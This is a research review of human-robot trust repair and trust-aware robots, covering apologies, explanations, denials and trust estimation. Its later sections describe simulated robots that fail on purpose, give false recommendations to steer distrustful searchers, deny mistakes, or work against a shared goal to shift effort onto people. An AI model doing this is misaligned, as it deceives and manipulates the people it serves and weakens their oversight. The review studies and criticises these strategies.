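*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared lapses caused by error with lapses caused by choice. In a computer simulation, 44 students each carried out two military scouting missions behind a partner who was supposed to detect explosives. Half the students followed a four-legged robot and half followed a human soldier. On each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling but harmless. After one mission's explosion, the partner said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. After the other's, it said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations included the admission "I know this exposed you to danger."

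Students rated the partner three times on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages below combine ratings of the robot and the soldier because Kox and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
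| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that trust is harder to repair after a choice than after an error. For an operator, though, the explanation was useful even though it lowered trust. The students learned that their partner would trade their safety for speed, and their rating of its benevolence fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that such drops can be sensible, since the aim is calibrated trust rather than maximum trust.

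The higher ability ratings after the error are harder to justify. The students had just heard that the sensor was too weak, and nobody had replaced it, yet they rated the partner's ability higher than before they heard this. Some of them apparently blamed the sensor rather than the partner. That makes some sense for a soldier carrying a device, but very little for a robot, because the sensor is part of the robot. Ability ratings also rose by a similar amount after the choice, so part of the recovery may have come from a few more minutes without an explosion. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether this was the case.

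The weak-sensor explanation restored more trust, though it arguably gave more reason for caution. A weak sensor could miss an explosive on any path, whereas a robot that takes risks when it is late is dangerous only then, and an operator might be able to order it to take the safe route.

### Apologies, denials, promises and repeated failures

Explanations are one of four common kinds of trust repair, or attempts to restore trust after a lapse. Esterwood describes how each is thought to work. Explanations are the only kind supposed to work by informing people. Apologies encourage people to forgive, while promises encourage them to forget by moving their attention from past to future behaviour. Denials shift the blame and mostly rely on misinforming people.

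To compare apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways to repair trust, Esterwood built a simulated warehouse in which a person and a robot process ten boxes. The robot picks a box, and the person checks its serial number against a display. A wrong box causes a delay, and letting it through loses a point. *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023) describes an experiment with 240 people whose robot made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each. None of the strategies fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up about equally effective, and denials were the least effective.

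Robert, Esterwood's co-author, compares the result to "three strikes and you're out" and worries that people will work around a robot that could have improved. But a robot that picks three wrong boxes out of ten is right 70% of the time, so an apology that fully restored people's opinion of its ability would have left them with an inaccurate one.

Robots' attempts to repair trust have small effects overall. A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants, all comparing a repair attempt with no repair (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

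Whether a robot repeats the same failure also matters. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a real robot arm that failed three times. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved as if placing a piece it had never picked up. People who saw one failure repeated lowered their ratings of the robot less than people who saw three different ones, perhaps because they blamed a single faulty part.

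In one study, a robot arm either ignored its failure, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault (a misplaced piece or a failed grasp). People rated both robots that acknowledged a failure above the one that didn't, even though the vaguer message gave no cause. That message still showed them that the robot could detect its own failures, whereas an arm that carries on with an empty gripper needs constant watching. However, both messages included an apology, and the robot that named the fault also corrected it, so the ratings don't isolate the value of the explanation.

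An apology that doesn't explain the failure seems mainly to improve how people feel about interacting with the robot. In Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues' *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (2025), a four-legged robot that failed at a construction task showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Among 30 participants, this recovered 44% of the lost trust when the robot had been delivering materials and 38% when it had been gathering information. Most of the recovery was on questions about interaction and communication, and less was on competence, about which the robot had given no new information.

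### When the message comes

A robot's apology or promise can have no clear effect right after a mistake but restore people's willingness to follow it a few minutes later. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), a simulated robot led people to a meeting room by either a direct or a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. During the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had taken the direct route, compared with 24% if it had taken the roundabout one. After a roundabout route, an apology or promise in the meeting room made no significant difference, but either one during the emergency brought the share back to about the level seen with the direct route.

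Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the comparison and found that 23% of participants followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. The latter figure fell to 53% when the late message stayed up for only three seconds. Without the emergency, about half of the participants followed the robot whether the message came early or late.

Both teams excluded people who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards, which removed 234 of 558 people in the second study. This may exaggerate the advantage of late messages, because people have to be looking at the robot during the emergency to read one, and those who are looking at it may be more likely to follow it anyway.

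Robinette and colleagues recommend that a robot wait to apologize until it next needs someone's trust. This is good advice for getting people to follow the robot, but "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room" contains no information about the exit, and a person with 30 seconds to escape has no time to look for any. The robot's other successful message, "This exit is closer," was false because the marked exit was about as close, but people accepted it without checking. A warning that the robot is still unreliable would presumably also work better at that moment, but these experiments tested only messages meant to regain people's trust.

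### Reasons that sound wrong from a robot

People do not always believe a robot's explanation. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked 292 Americans to imagine that a stranger, either a person or a small humanoid robot, offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The stranger explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated this explanation's plausibility at 5.45 when it came from a human and 2.75 when it came from a robot. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the stranger, and the less willing they were to eat the cookie.

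The scenario involved no failure, and Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility rather than varying it, so suspicious people may simply have found the story less believable. But the finding matters for repairing trust because most of the methods robots use to do so are based on human manners. Esterwood reports that people thought a human-like robot had less integrity than a machine-like one when it apologized, issued a denial or made a promise.

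Suspicion protects operators from false explanations only when those explanations sound odd. "There was a smudge on my camera" sounds plausible from a robot whether or not there was a smudge. A true explanation can also sound strange. If a robot stops because a reflection in a polished floor looked like a hole, an operator might well disbelieve the explanation and then be unprepared for the next polished floor.

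### Whether the robot deserves the trust

Most research on trust repair counts a return of trust as a success, but it is one only if the robot is reliable enough to justify that trust. If a scout robot's camera is still broken, even a sincere-sounding message that persuades a searcher to go back in without gear does harm.

This happened in the delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, though the stakes were points rather than injuries. Participants played hospital workers who could send a robot with medicines or steer it by hand. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. Sending the robot therefore earned an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), far less than steering it did. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it to match steering by hand.

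After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used the choices of 16 people to estimate how likely a person was to keep high trust, or to regain it after losing it.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
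| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Success | 100% | 21% |

The long explanation regained trust better than any other message. In one version, the robot blamed a smudged camera and said that a staff member had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". But the chance of success stayed at 75% whatever the robot said. In the fitted model, people with high trust always sent the robot on simple deliveries, while people with low trust did so about half the time. Each person who regained trust because of the message would therefore lose about nine points per simple delivery. The estimates for individual messages are rough because there were so few participants, but under the scoring rules, sending the robot on more simple deliveries would lower people's expected scores.

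Denials were the best way to preserve trust in the hospital but the worst in the warehouse, probably because warehouse workers could see from the serial number that the robot had picked the wrong box, while hospital workers could not tell whether a patient had been absent. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials. A true denial is useful, though, because a worker who learns that nobody was there to take the delivery has no reason to trust the robot less.

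Seeing the robot succeed restored people's trust more than any message did. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that success could do this without any message. The researchers showed 326 people videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined the bets with people's stated confidence into a score from −5 to 5. The average score fell by 3.4 points after the arm failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze, but by only 0.7 after it smoothly threw away a stapler instead. After two videos of the robot succeeding, people were again willing to bet on it, whichever failure they had seen.

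In one version, the arm threw away a reusable flask, and 42% of viewers thought it had succeeded. Mistakes that a robot carries out smoothly may therefore need an explanation more than clumsy ones do. Reporting the mistake would lower people's opinion of the robot, but they would be better off knowing about it.

### What would help with the next decision

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of a human apology: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. An operator deciding whether to rely on the robot again needs to know what caused the lapse, in what conditions it will recur, and what, if anything, has changed since. Most parts of an apology are unnecessary for that decision.

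Suppose the scout makes 100 "safe" reports, half of them in dusty streets. Dust on the lens makes 10 of those 50 wrong, and only one of the other 50 is wrong. If an apology after the first bad report restores the searcher's trust, the searcher will enter nearly all the remaining dangerous buildings without protective gear. A searcher who stops trusting the robot will wear the gear every time and lose about 100 minutes. If the robot explains that dust caused the error and will cause more, the searcher can wear the gear only in dusty streets, losing about 50 minutes and meeting one unexpected danger. If someone then fits a lens cover, the searcher needs to know that too, and preferably whether anyone has tested it.

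When a robot has made a deliberate choice, the cause to explain is its priority. In the study by Kox and colleagues, the scouts heard that their robot partner had put speed first, but not whether it would do so again or whether they could tell it not to. When a robot refuses a request, the most useful addition to its explanation may be when it will be free.

Explaining a failure and promising improvement demands more of a robot than apologizing does. The robot has to find the true cause, which a language model reading a log may fail to do, and determine whether a repair worked. "This won't happen again" is a prediction, and it is better left out if the robot can't support it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Nesset and others in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had stayed silent.

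None of these experiments measured whether a message improved the operator's next decision, although several recorded behaviour as well as ratings. The evacuation studies counted who followed the robot, but its exit was about as good as the marked one. The bets in Violette and colleagues' study were real predictions, but the robot gave no explanations. Mangalindan and colleagues' study included both messages and choices with a known best answer, but the robot's messages were unrelated to how it would perform.

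A direct test could use a robot with two faults, one that a technician has repaired and one that still appears in certain conditions. After the first failures, some participants would get a true explanation of both faults, and others would get only an apology. Researchers would then measure how well each group could tell the robot's correct decisions from its incorrect ones in later tasks. The explanation should improve this ability, while the apology should have no effect on it.

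## Robots that estimate the operator's trust and act on it

After a failure, one operator may still trust the robot too much while another has almost stopped using it, and the same message won't suit both. Some researchers therefore want robots to estimate each operator's trust and act on the estimate. Such a robot treats trust as a hidden fact, much as the scout treated the presence of gunmen, and repeats four steps:

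1. It records what the operator does, such as overriding it, hesitating or stepping back.
2. It updates the probability of each possible level of trust, using a model of how people at each level behave.
3. It predicts how each available action or message would affect both the task and the operator's trust.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected score over the rest of the job.

Because the robot plans ahead in the last step, it may accept a worse result now to raise or lower the operator's trust later.

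*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) fits such a model to data from 196 people who searched buildings with advice from a simulated robot. The model has two levels of trust, high and low, and gives a new operator an 87% chance of starting at high. In the model, people with high trust follow 97.9% of recommendations, and people with low trust reject 99.7%. If an operator rejects the first recommendation, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that their trust is high to about 13%, ignoring any change in trust caused by the recommendation itself.

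A single decision is nearly conclusive evidence of whether the operator trusts the robot, because "trust" in this model means almost the same as agreement. If the operator rejected the recommendation after seeing a gunman at the window, the robot would still infer that they distrust it.

### Reading trust from behaviour

The hospital delivery model by Mangalindan and colleagues has a similar weakness. Whenever a person with high trust steered the robot by hand, the model estimated an 86% chance that their trust had dropped. But steering by hand earned more points on average than sending the robot, so someone who had worked out the scoring would look distrustful. A robot acting on that estimate might try to rebuild the trust of a person who was already making the right choice.

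Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, tested subtler signals of trust. Fourteen people each held a beaker while a robot arm poured in salt that they believed was a hazardous chemical. After each pour, they said whether they preferred the new movement or the best one so far. A model predicted these preferences with 84% accuracy from signals such as reaction time, attention to the task, head movement and how closely the speed of the person's hand matched the arm's.

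That figure is probably too high. The researchers had only 210 real comparisons, so they added 630 synthetic ones and labelled each based on the real ones nearest to it. They seem to have done this before setting aside the test data. If so, the test data partly repeated the training data. The model also only compares two movements, so it can't be used to determine whether a person's trust is too high or too low for the robot they work with.

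Participants also differed in how their attention related to their preferences. One tended to prefer movements during which they paid more attention to the task, and another preferred those during which they paid less, so a robot that interpreted attention the same way for both would misjudge one of them.

How a person moves around a robot may also indicate how much they trust it. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) had 22 people each work with two wheeled robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that a loss of synchrony could give early warning of falling trust, even when the robot has made no obvious mistake, but they tested only a small group on one kind of task.

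### Clearing a table

The best-known trust-aware robot, described by Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, clears a table of three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. It reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object themselves. The model's state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which the robot can't observe directly.

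Trust affects the person's estimate, *b*, of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object. The person then weighs the points for success, *r*ₛ, against the points for failure, *r*_f. The chance that they let the robot continue is

*S*(*b* × *r*ₛ + (1 − *b*) × *r*_f)

where *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Stepping in always earns zero. The last two columns below apply the formula to a doubtful person and a confident one.

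| Object | Points for success | Points for failure | Lets the robot continue if *b* = 50% | Lets the robot continue if *b* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 62% | 71% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 27% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 5% | 86% |

After each object, the model multiplies the previous level of trust by one number and adds a second, with some random variation. Chen and colleagues estimated these numbers separately for each object and outcome, using data from 222 online participants who rated their trust after every step. Trust rose after a success and fell after a failure, with the steepest falls when it had been high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

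The robot starts with the bottles because a doubtful person will probably let it take one. Dropping a bottle loses no points, and each success makes the person less doubtful. If the robot never fails, reaching for the glass when the person's estimate is 50% earns an average of 0.14 points, because the person will almost certainly stop it. Waiting until the estimate has risen to 90% increases the average to about 2.6.

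Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. They tested both on 201 people who watched videos online and on 20 who worked with a real arm, ten per robot. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments. Online, people with that robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With the real arm, nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and people intervened 71% less often on the glass.

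These numbers make the evidence for estimating trust look stronger than it is. A robot with a fixed rule to take the safest object first would have behaved much the same, but the researchers didn't test one. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. The model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one that left it out, even though it had two adjustable numbers per object rather than one.

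The robot in these experiments never failed, so every intervention was a mistake. Lifting plastic bottles is also poor evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass. If this robot had handled bottles well but not glasses, the same strategy would have led people to let it break the glass.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues simulated that case with a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would lose the team 7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. The robot's best plan was now to reach for the glass first, while trust was still low.

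They then gave the robot the option of failing deliberately and lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points. In the best plan, the robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person stops it, their trust is evidently low enough that they are likely to intervene when it reaches for the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot drops the bottles on purpose to lower their trust before it reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

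Lowering trust on purpose can therefore improve the score, at least in a simulation, and maximising trust can reduce it. Nobody has shown that this strategy works on people, since Chen and colleagues didn't test it on any. The advantage is also small and depends on the restrictions they put on the robot arm, which couldn't speak and had to reach for every object in turn. A robot that could leave the glass alone, or display the words "I usually drop glasses", wouldn't need to drop bottles. The message would also lower trust in the robot's handling of glasses, where trust was too high, whereas dropping bottles makes a person doubt its handling of bottles, which was fine.

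### Explaining more or less

A robot can also act on its estimate of trust more gently, by changing how much it explains. In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, the robot recommended light or heavy armour before each building search. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Half the buildings held gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. At the lowest level of transparency, it gave only its finding and recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the highest level also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

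People had little reason to trust this robot when it recommended light armour, because following that advice without checking added an average of 9 seconds, while wearing heavy armour regardless added 7. The thermal images could make light armour worthwhile by letting people look for gunmen themselves. In most situations, the images were also more likely than the other levels to move people from high trust to low, which Akash and colleagues attribute to better-informed decisions.

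Their adaptive robot estimated trust from whether people followed its advice, and workload from how quickly they responded. The researchers set how much correct decisions counted relative to speed. With equal weights, the robot never showed the images, because they took too long to study. When correct decisions carried 91% or 95% of the weight, it showed the images to people whose trust was very probably high, so that they would look at them before agreeing with its advice.

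Akash and colleagues tested these three settings on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. Always showing the images produced the best decisions but slow responses, while always withholding them produced the worst decisions but fast responses. All three adaptive settings fell in between on both measures. The 91% setting led to better but slower decisions than the middle level of transparency.

A robot that picked its level at random would probably have had intermediate results too. To show that estimating trust helps, a study would have to find that people make better decisions with an adaptive robot than with a random mix of levels that takes them the same amount of time. Akash and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

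Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, in *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, a proposal from Georgia Tech, would have the robot estimate the operator's ability as well as their trust. Their task is Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a secret code of four colours. The robot decides at each turn whether to suggest a move, whether to explain it and how. Its reward is

*α* × (extra progress thanks to the robot) − *β* × (effort of evaluating what the robot says)

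where *α* and *β* set how much each part counts. A robot with this reward would gain nothing from an explanation that merely got its suggestion accepted, and it would leave a capable player alone.

Natarajan and colleagues had not yet tested the adaptive robot. Their preliminary data came from 36 people, who each saw one of three types of explanation. The most useful type showed which factors had mattered most to the suggestion. It helped strong players both to accept good suggestions and to reject bad ones, but it helped weak players only to accept good ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, because only about a dozen people saw each type, and dividing them into strong and weak players made the groups even smaller. If it holds up, a robot that judged ability correctly could identify which people can use its explanations to catch its mistakes.

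### Machines that ask for help

A robot can also ask the operator to take over. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that asks for help only when it is likely to be useful, taking into account signs that the robot is stuck and an estimate of the operator's expertise. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), the decision depends partly on the operator's trust, which can't be observed directly.

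*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine's requests for help, using an image classifier rather than a robot. In each session, a person saw 50 clear photographs of things such as ships and deer. For each one, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. They didn't see the classifier's label until afterwards, so that signal was their main clue.

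Each person worked with two versions, both right about 80% of the time. One judged its own confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other had a second neural network trained specifically to predict whether the label was correct. These are the averages from the first round of the experiment:

| | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
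|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers (of about 40 correct labels) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Errors let through (of about 10) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

By these figures, discrimination (*d′*) rose from about 0.8 to 2.0. Reported trust rose by about 34% in this round and 52% in the second, although the classifier was no more accurate. As with the scout's stated confidence, the extra trust seems deserved.

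Only eight people took part in each round, all of them engineers and scientists at the laboratory that built the system. The experiment also can't show whether estimating trust helped, because both versions adjusted their requests to the person's behaviour and differed in how well they assessed themselves.

In the first round, the classifier requested help when its confidence fell below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold dropped by five points when the person ignored a request and rose by five when they took over without one. This is worrying because an operator who is too busy or too trusting to respond would get fewer requests, though they may need them most.

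### Recommending the opposite

The robot that drops bottles and the classifier that stops asking both adapt to a prediction of what the person will do. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) examines the consequences of such predictions by simulating a searcher and a scout robot at 15 sites. The searcher's trust followed the two-counter model described earlier, and their chance of following a recommendation equalled their trust. The study compared two models of what searchers do when they don't follow a recommendation. In the "disuse" model, they use their own judgement, based on a briefing about each site. In the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

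Suppose the searcher's trust is 0.3, and the robot's sensors indicate that gear would be the better choice. Under reverse psychology, the searcher has a 30% chance of wearing gear if the robot recommends it and a 70% chance if the robot recommends no gear. A robot that maximises the expected score therefore recommends no gear.

If there is a threat, the searcher learns that the recommendation was wrong and trusts the robot less, which makes the next false recommendation more effective. In this model, a searcher with trust of 0.1 is as easy to steer as one with trust of 0.9. Failures also change trust faster than successes do, so when trust is near the middle, the robot can make the searcher's response predictable most quickly by lowering trust. It therefore begins to mislead searchers whose trust is still slightly above 0.5.

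This robot deceived people without being programmed to. It did so because its score was based on injuries and time, not honesty, and it predicted that distrustful people would do the opposite of what it advised.

Under the disuse model, the manipulation disappears. Let *t* be the searcher's trust and *q* the chance that they would choose gear on their own. The searcher chooses gear with probability *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q* if the robot recommends it and (1 − *t*) × *q* if the robot recommends the opposite, so the honest recommendation is never worse.

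The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and searchers whose trust started at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the robot assumes | What distrustful searchers really do | Reward | Score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | The opposite | Task only | −768 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | The opposite | Task plus trust bonus | −833 | 0.35 |
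| Reverse psychology | Use their own judgement | Task only | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Use their own judgement | Task plus trust bonus | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Use their own judgement | Task only | −711 | 0.48 |

Manipulation helped only when the robot was right about the searcher's psychology. No people took part in the simulation, and it seems unlikely that many searchers would consistently do the opposite of what a robot recommended when their lives depended on it. But robots can exploit other predictable reactions. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) simulated a robot and a person moving a table together. When the robot's model assumed that the person trusted it, the robot began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person took this as a sign that the robot needed to conserve effort, and did more of the work. The outcome was better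 for both, so the manipulation is less obviously wrong, but the robot still got the person to do more by acting against their shared goal.

### Rewarding the robot for trust

Guo and colleagues first tried to remedy this with the trust bonus in the table. The robot earned extra points whenever its recommendation matched what the searcher then found. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and shrank to almost nothing by the fifteenth. It made the robot honest with most searchers early in the mission, including those whose trust was slightly below 0.5. At the last site, the robot misled distrustful searchers again because there were no later sites where it could benefit from having been honest.

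The size of such a bonus was guesswork until Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to limit what it costs the task. They assign a number, Φ, to every state of trust. For each move from a state *s* to the next state *s′*, the robot receives a bonus of

*γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ*, slightly less than 1, makes later points count for less. When the discounted bonuses are added up over *N* sites, the middle terms cancel, leaving *γ*ᴺ × Φ(end) − Φ(start). The robot can't change the start. It will therefore give up task points only to reach an end state with a higher Φ, and a designer who limits how much Φ can vary between end states also limits the loss.

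In their simulation, the searchers again did the opposite of what the robot advised when they distrusted it. When no loss was allowed, the robot manipulated them as before. With a limit of 30 points it was honest in more situations, and with a limit of 300 it was honest in most. The 300-point limit equals the loss from nearly three unprotected meetings with a threat, at 110 points each, although the actual loss can be much smaller.

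The guarantee covers only the task score, not the robot's honesty. In both papers, trust could rise only when the robot's recommendation proved right, so rewarding trust meant rewarding accuracy. A robot that could also talk would have easier ways to earn trust. In the hospital experiment, denying a mistake preserved high trust better than any other message, so a robot rewarded for keeping trust high could learn to deny its mistakes. Guo and colleagues note that a designer can instead reward the robot for moving trust towards a chosen level. That would remove the incentive to keep raising trust, but someone would have to know the right level, and a single level can't distinguish between bottles and glasses.

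### Should robots manage trust at all?

Webb and Hunt argue that teams in dangerous places need robots that estimate their operators' trust and act on it. Trust shifts during a mission, nobody can stop to fill in a questionnaire, and a team may fail if people won't work with a robot they need. They propose aiming for trust that is good enough for the task. A robot could build trust where it is too low, or reduce it by warning people in good time that a task may be beyond the robot's abilities.

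Their most attractive option is to give the person more control, which reduces the trust that the task requires. A slow rover mapping an empty building could work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would hand control back. If a robot had to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian escape, it would pass the decision to a person. This approach doesn't require anyone to change their opinion of the robot, but someone must have time to take over.

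The strongest objection to adjusting an operator's trust is that the operator's doubt is a safeguard against the robot's mistakes. If the robot can adjust that doubt, the safeguard depends on the robot's estimate of its own reliability. A scout robot that hasn't detected that its camera is broken would classify a searcher's scepticism as under-trust and try to correct it. Deliberate failures and false recommendations also make it harder for people to learn what a robot can do from how it behaves. An operator who knows that a robot sometimes drops things on purpose can't learn much about its ability from seeing it drop something.

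There is also little evidence that estimating operators' trust and acting on it helps. The table-clearing robot did better than one that started with the riskiest object, and adaptive transparency traded speed against accuracy. The large improvement in Warmsley and colleagues' experiment came from better self-assessment, which a machine can use without estimating anyone's trust.

A sensible rule would let the estimate influence when a robot gives true information, how much it gives and when it hands over control, but never what it recommends or whether it fails. Even then, a robot could learn to show its evidence only when that makes it look good. Showing the operator the estimate would help. Webb and Hunt suggest that robots might use trust estimates in explaining their decisions. If a screen shows that the thermal images have appeared because the operator accepted the last 12 recommendations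 within a second, the operator can look more carefully, or reply that all 12 were obviously right.

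## Trained operators at work and the rules on human oversight

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online participants, and many of the robots were simulated. Some people who would have to use a robot in a real emergency don't want it to make decisions at all, let alone manage their trust. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with ten mine rescue personnel and experts, seven of whom had worked in a real mine emergency. One interviewee summed up what a rescue robot should provide as "data—yes, decision-making—no".

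### What mine rescuers want from a robot

Robots have failed in mine rescues before. In the 2006 Sago disaster, a robot's tether tangled and the robot lost power within the first 40 feet. At Crandall Canyon in 2007, dust interfered with another robot's sensors and the ground was unstable. At Beaconsfield in Australia, rescuers couldn't use their robot because the tunnels were too cramped. Bakzadeh and colleagues connect these failures with the distrust they heard in the interviews.

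One interviewee wanted to see a robot's trials and check that it had been accurate. Another would not accept a system that failed even 1% of the time. To be reasonably confident that a robot fails less often than that, its makers would need about 300 consecutive runs without a failure, because a robot that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 299. The United States has had only a handful of underground mine disasters in the past decade, so the runs would have to come from trials, which would need to include dust and smoke, as the interviewees also requested.

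Another comment set a much lower standard, that a robot needs no further checking once it has a history and a successful mission. A robot that fails 30% of its missions would have a 70% chance of passing that test on any given mission. One rescuer wanted to control the robot's actions "unless I'm desperate", which shows that need can lead people to rely on a robot they don't trust much.

The rescuers' first priority was data on gas (methane, carbon monoxide and oxygen), and one said that without air quality numbers the rest was irrelevant. They also asked for danger thresholds in red and green, and for maps showing roof falls, water and refuge chambers. One warned that a drone's propellers could change the gas concentration it was measuring, so a drone could transmit its reading accurately and still mislead a team that didn't know about this effect.

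They also had more time than the searcher at the door. Several wanted an update every 10 or 15 minutes, and one said this left time to think and plan. But they wanted to be told immediately if the robot found a fire, an explosive or a person.

None of the interviewees whom Bakzadeh and colleagues quote asked for the reasons behind a robot's decision. This is weak evidence that they wouldn't want reasons, because the questions covered topics such as mapping, gas and control, and a robot that only collects data has few decisions to explain. Bakzadeh and colleagues recommend displaying the robot's confidence and past errors, but they haven't built or tested such a display. The study also had few interviewees, and all but the first were recruited through recommendations.

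### Working beside a robot arm

People who assemble things with a robot arm seem to want similar information at a faster pace. Pro²Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026) summarises a study in which people worked with a six-jointed arm to assemble a bicycle, thought aloud as they did so, and were interviewed. They wanted continuous feedback on what the arm was doing. They preferred guidance that fitted the situation over complex or generic explanations, and liked short texts and signal lights.

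Pro²Future's *Adaptive Explainability in Human-Robot Collaboration*, which appears to describe the same project, reports that it took place in a controlled laboratory. The arm occasionally paused or made delivery errors, and participants wanted guidance most when something unexpected happened. Neither account states that the participants were factory workers. Both report what people liked, which may differ from what would help them catch a mistake. For example, a green light can correctly show that the arm is running while the arm hands over the wrong part.

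Explanations designed for engineers may be of little use on a factory floor. Standard explanation methods rank the inputs that most influenced a result, and the survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) states that operators can rarely act on this output. In its example of a system that estimates workers' fatigue, one such method identified the speed of chest rotation and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors. A dashboard shows a fatigue score but doesn't turn the score or the predictors into an instruction, such as changing who works at which station.

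Workers may also question whether a task needs a robot. In *Achieving Meaningful Collaboration* (2025), researchers took a prototype robot for repairing fan blades to the work floor and interviewed the skilled workers there. Their feedback led to changes in the layout, ergonomics and software. For one type of blade, it also led to a purely mechanical device, which makes no decisions that would need explaining.

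### A robot with nobody behind the curtain

In many experiments, such as the one in a smoke-filled hallway at Georgia Tech, a hidden person controls the robot, so participants don't encounter many of the failures that operators meet in practice. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* reports a pilot in which a small talking robot worked without a hidden controller. The 29 participants came from a Canadian university and were not trained operators. Each worked alone with the robot to find out who had taken a missing laboratory robot and where it was.

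In the first puzzle, the robot knew the culprit but could answer only yes-or-no questions about 24 suspects. In the second, it could only suggest ways to interpret a set of technical logs. One version of the robot offered encouragement and help when it detected hesitation or frustration, while the other mostly waited for questions.

Speech recognition failed so badly in five sessions that the researchers left them out of the main analysis. In the remaining 24, trust on one questionnaire averaged 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the other. Puzzle accuracy was 66% and 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers included the five failed sessions and adjusted for differences between participants, the estimated gain in trust fell from 15 points to 7, and the plausible range included zero.

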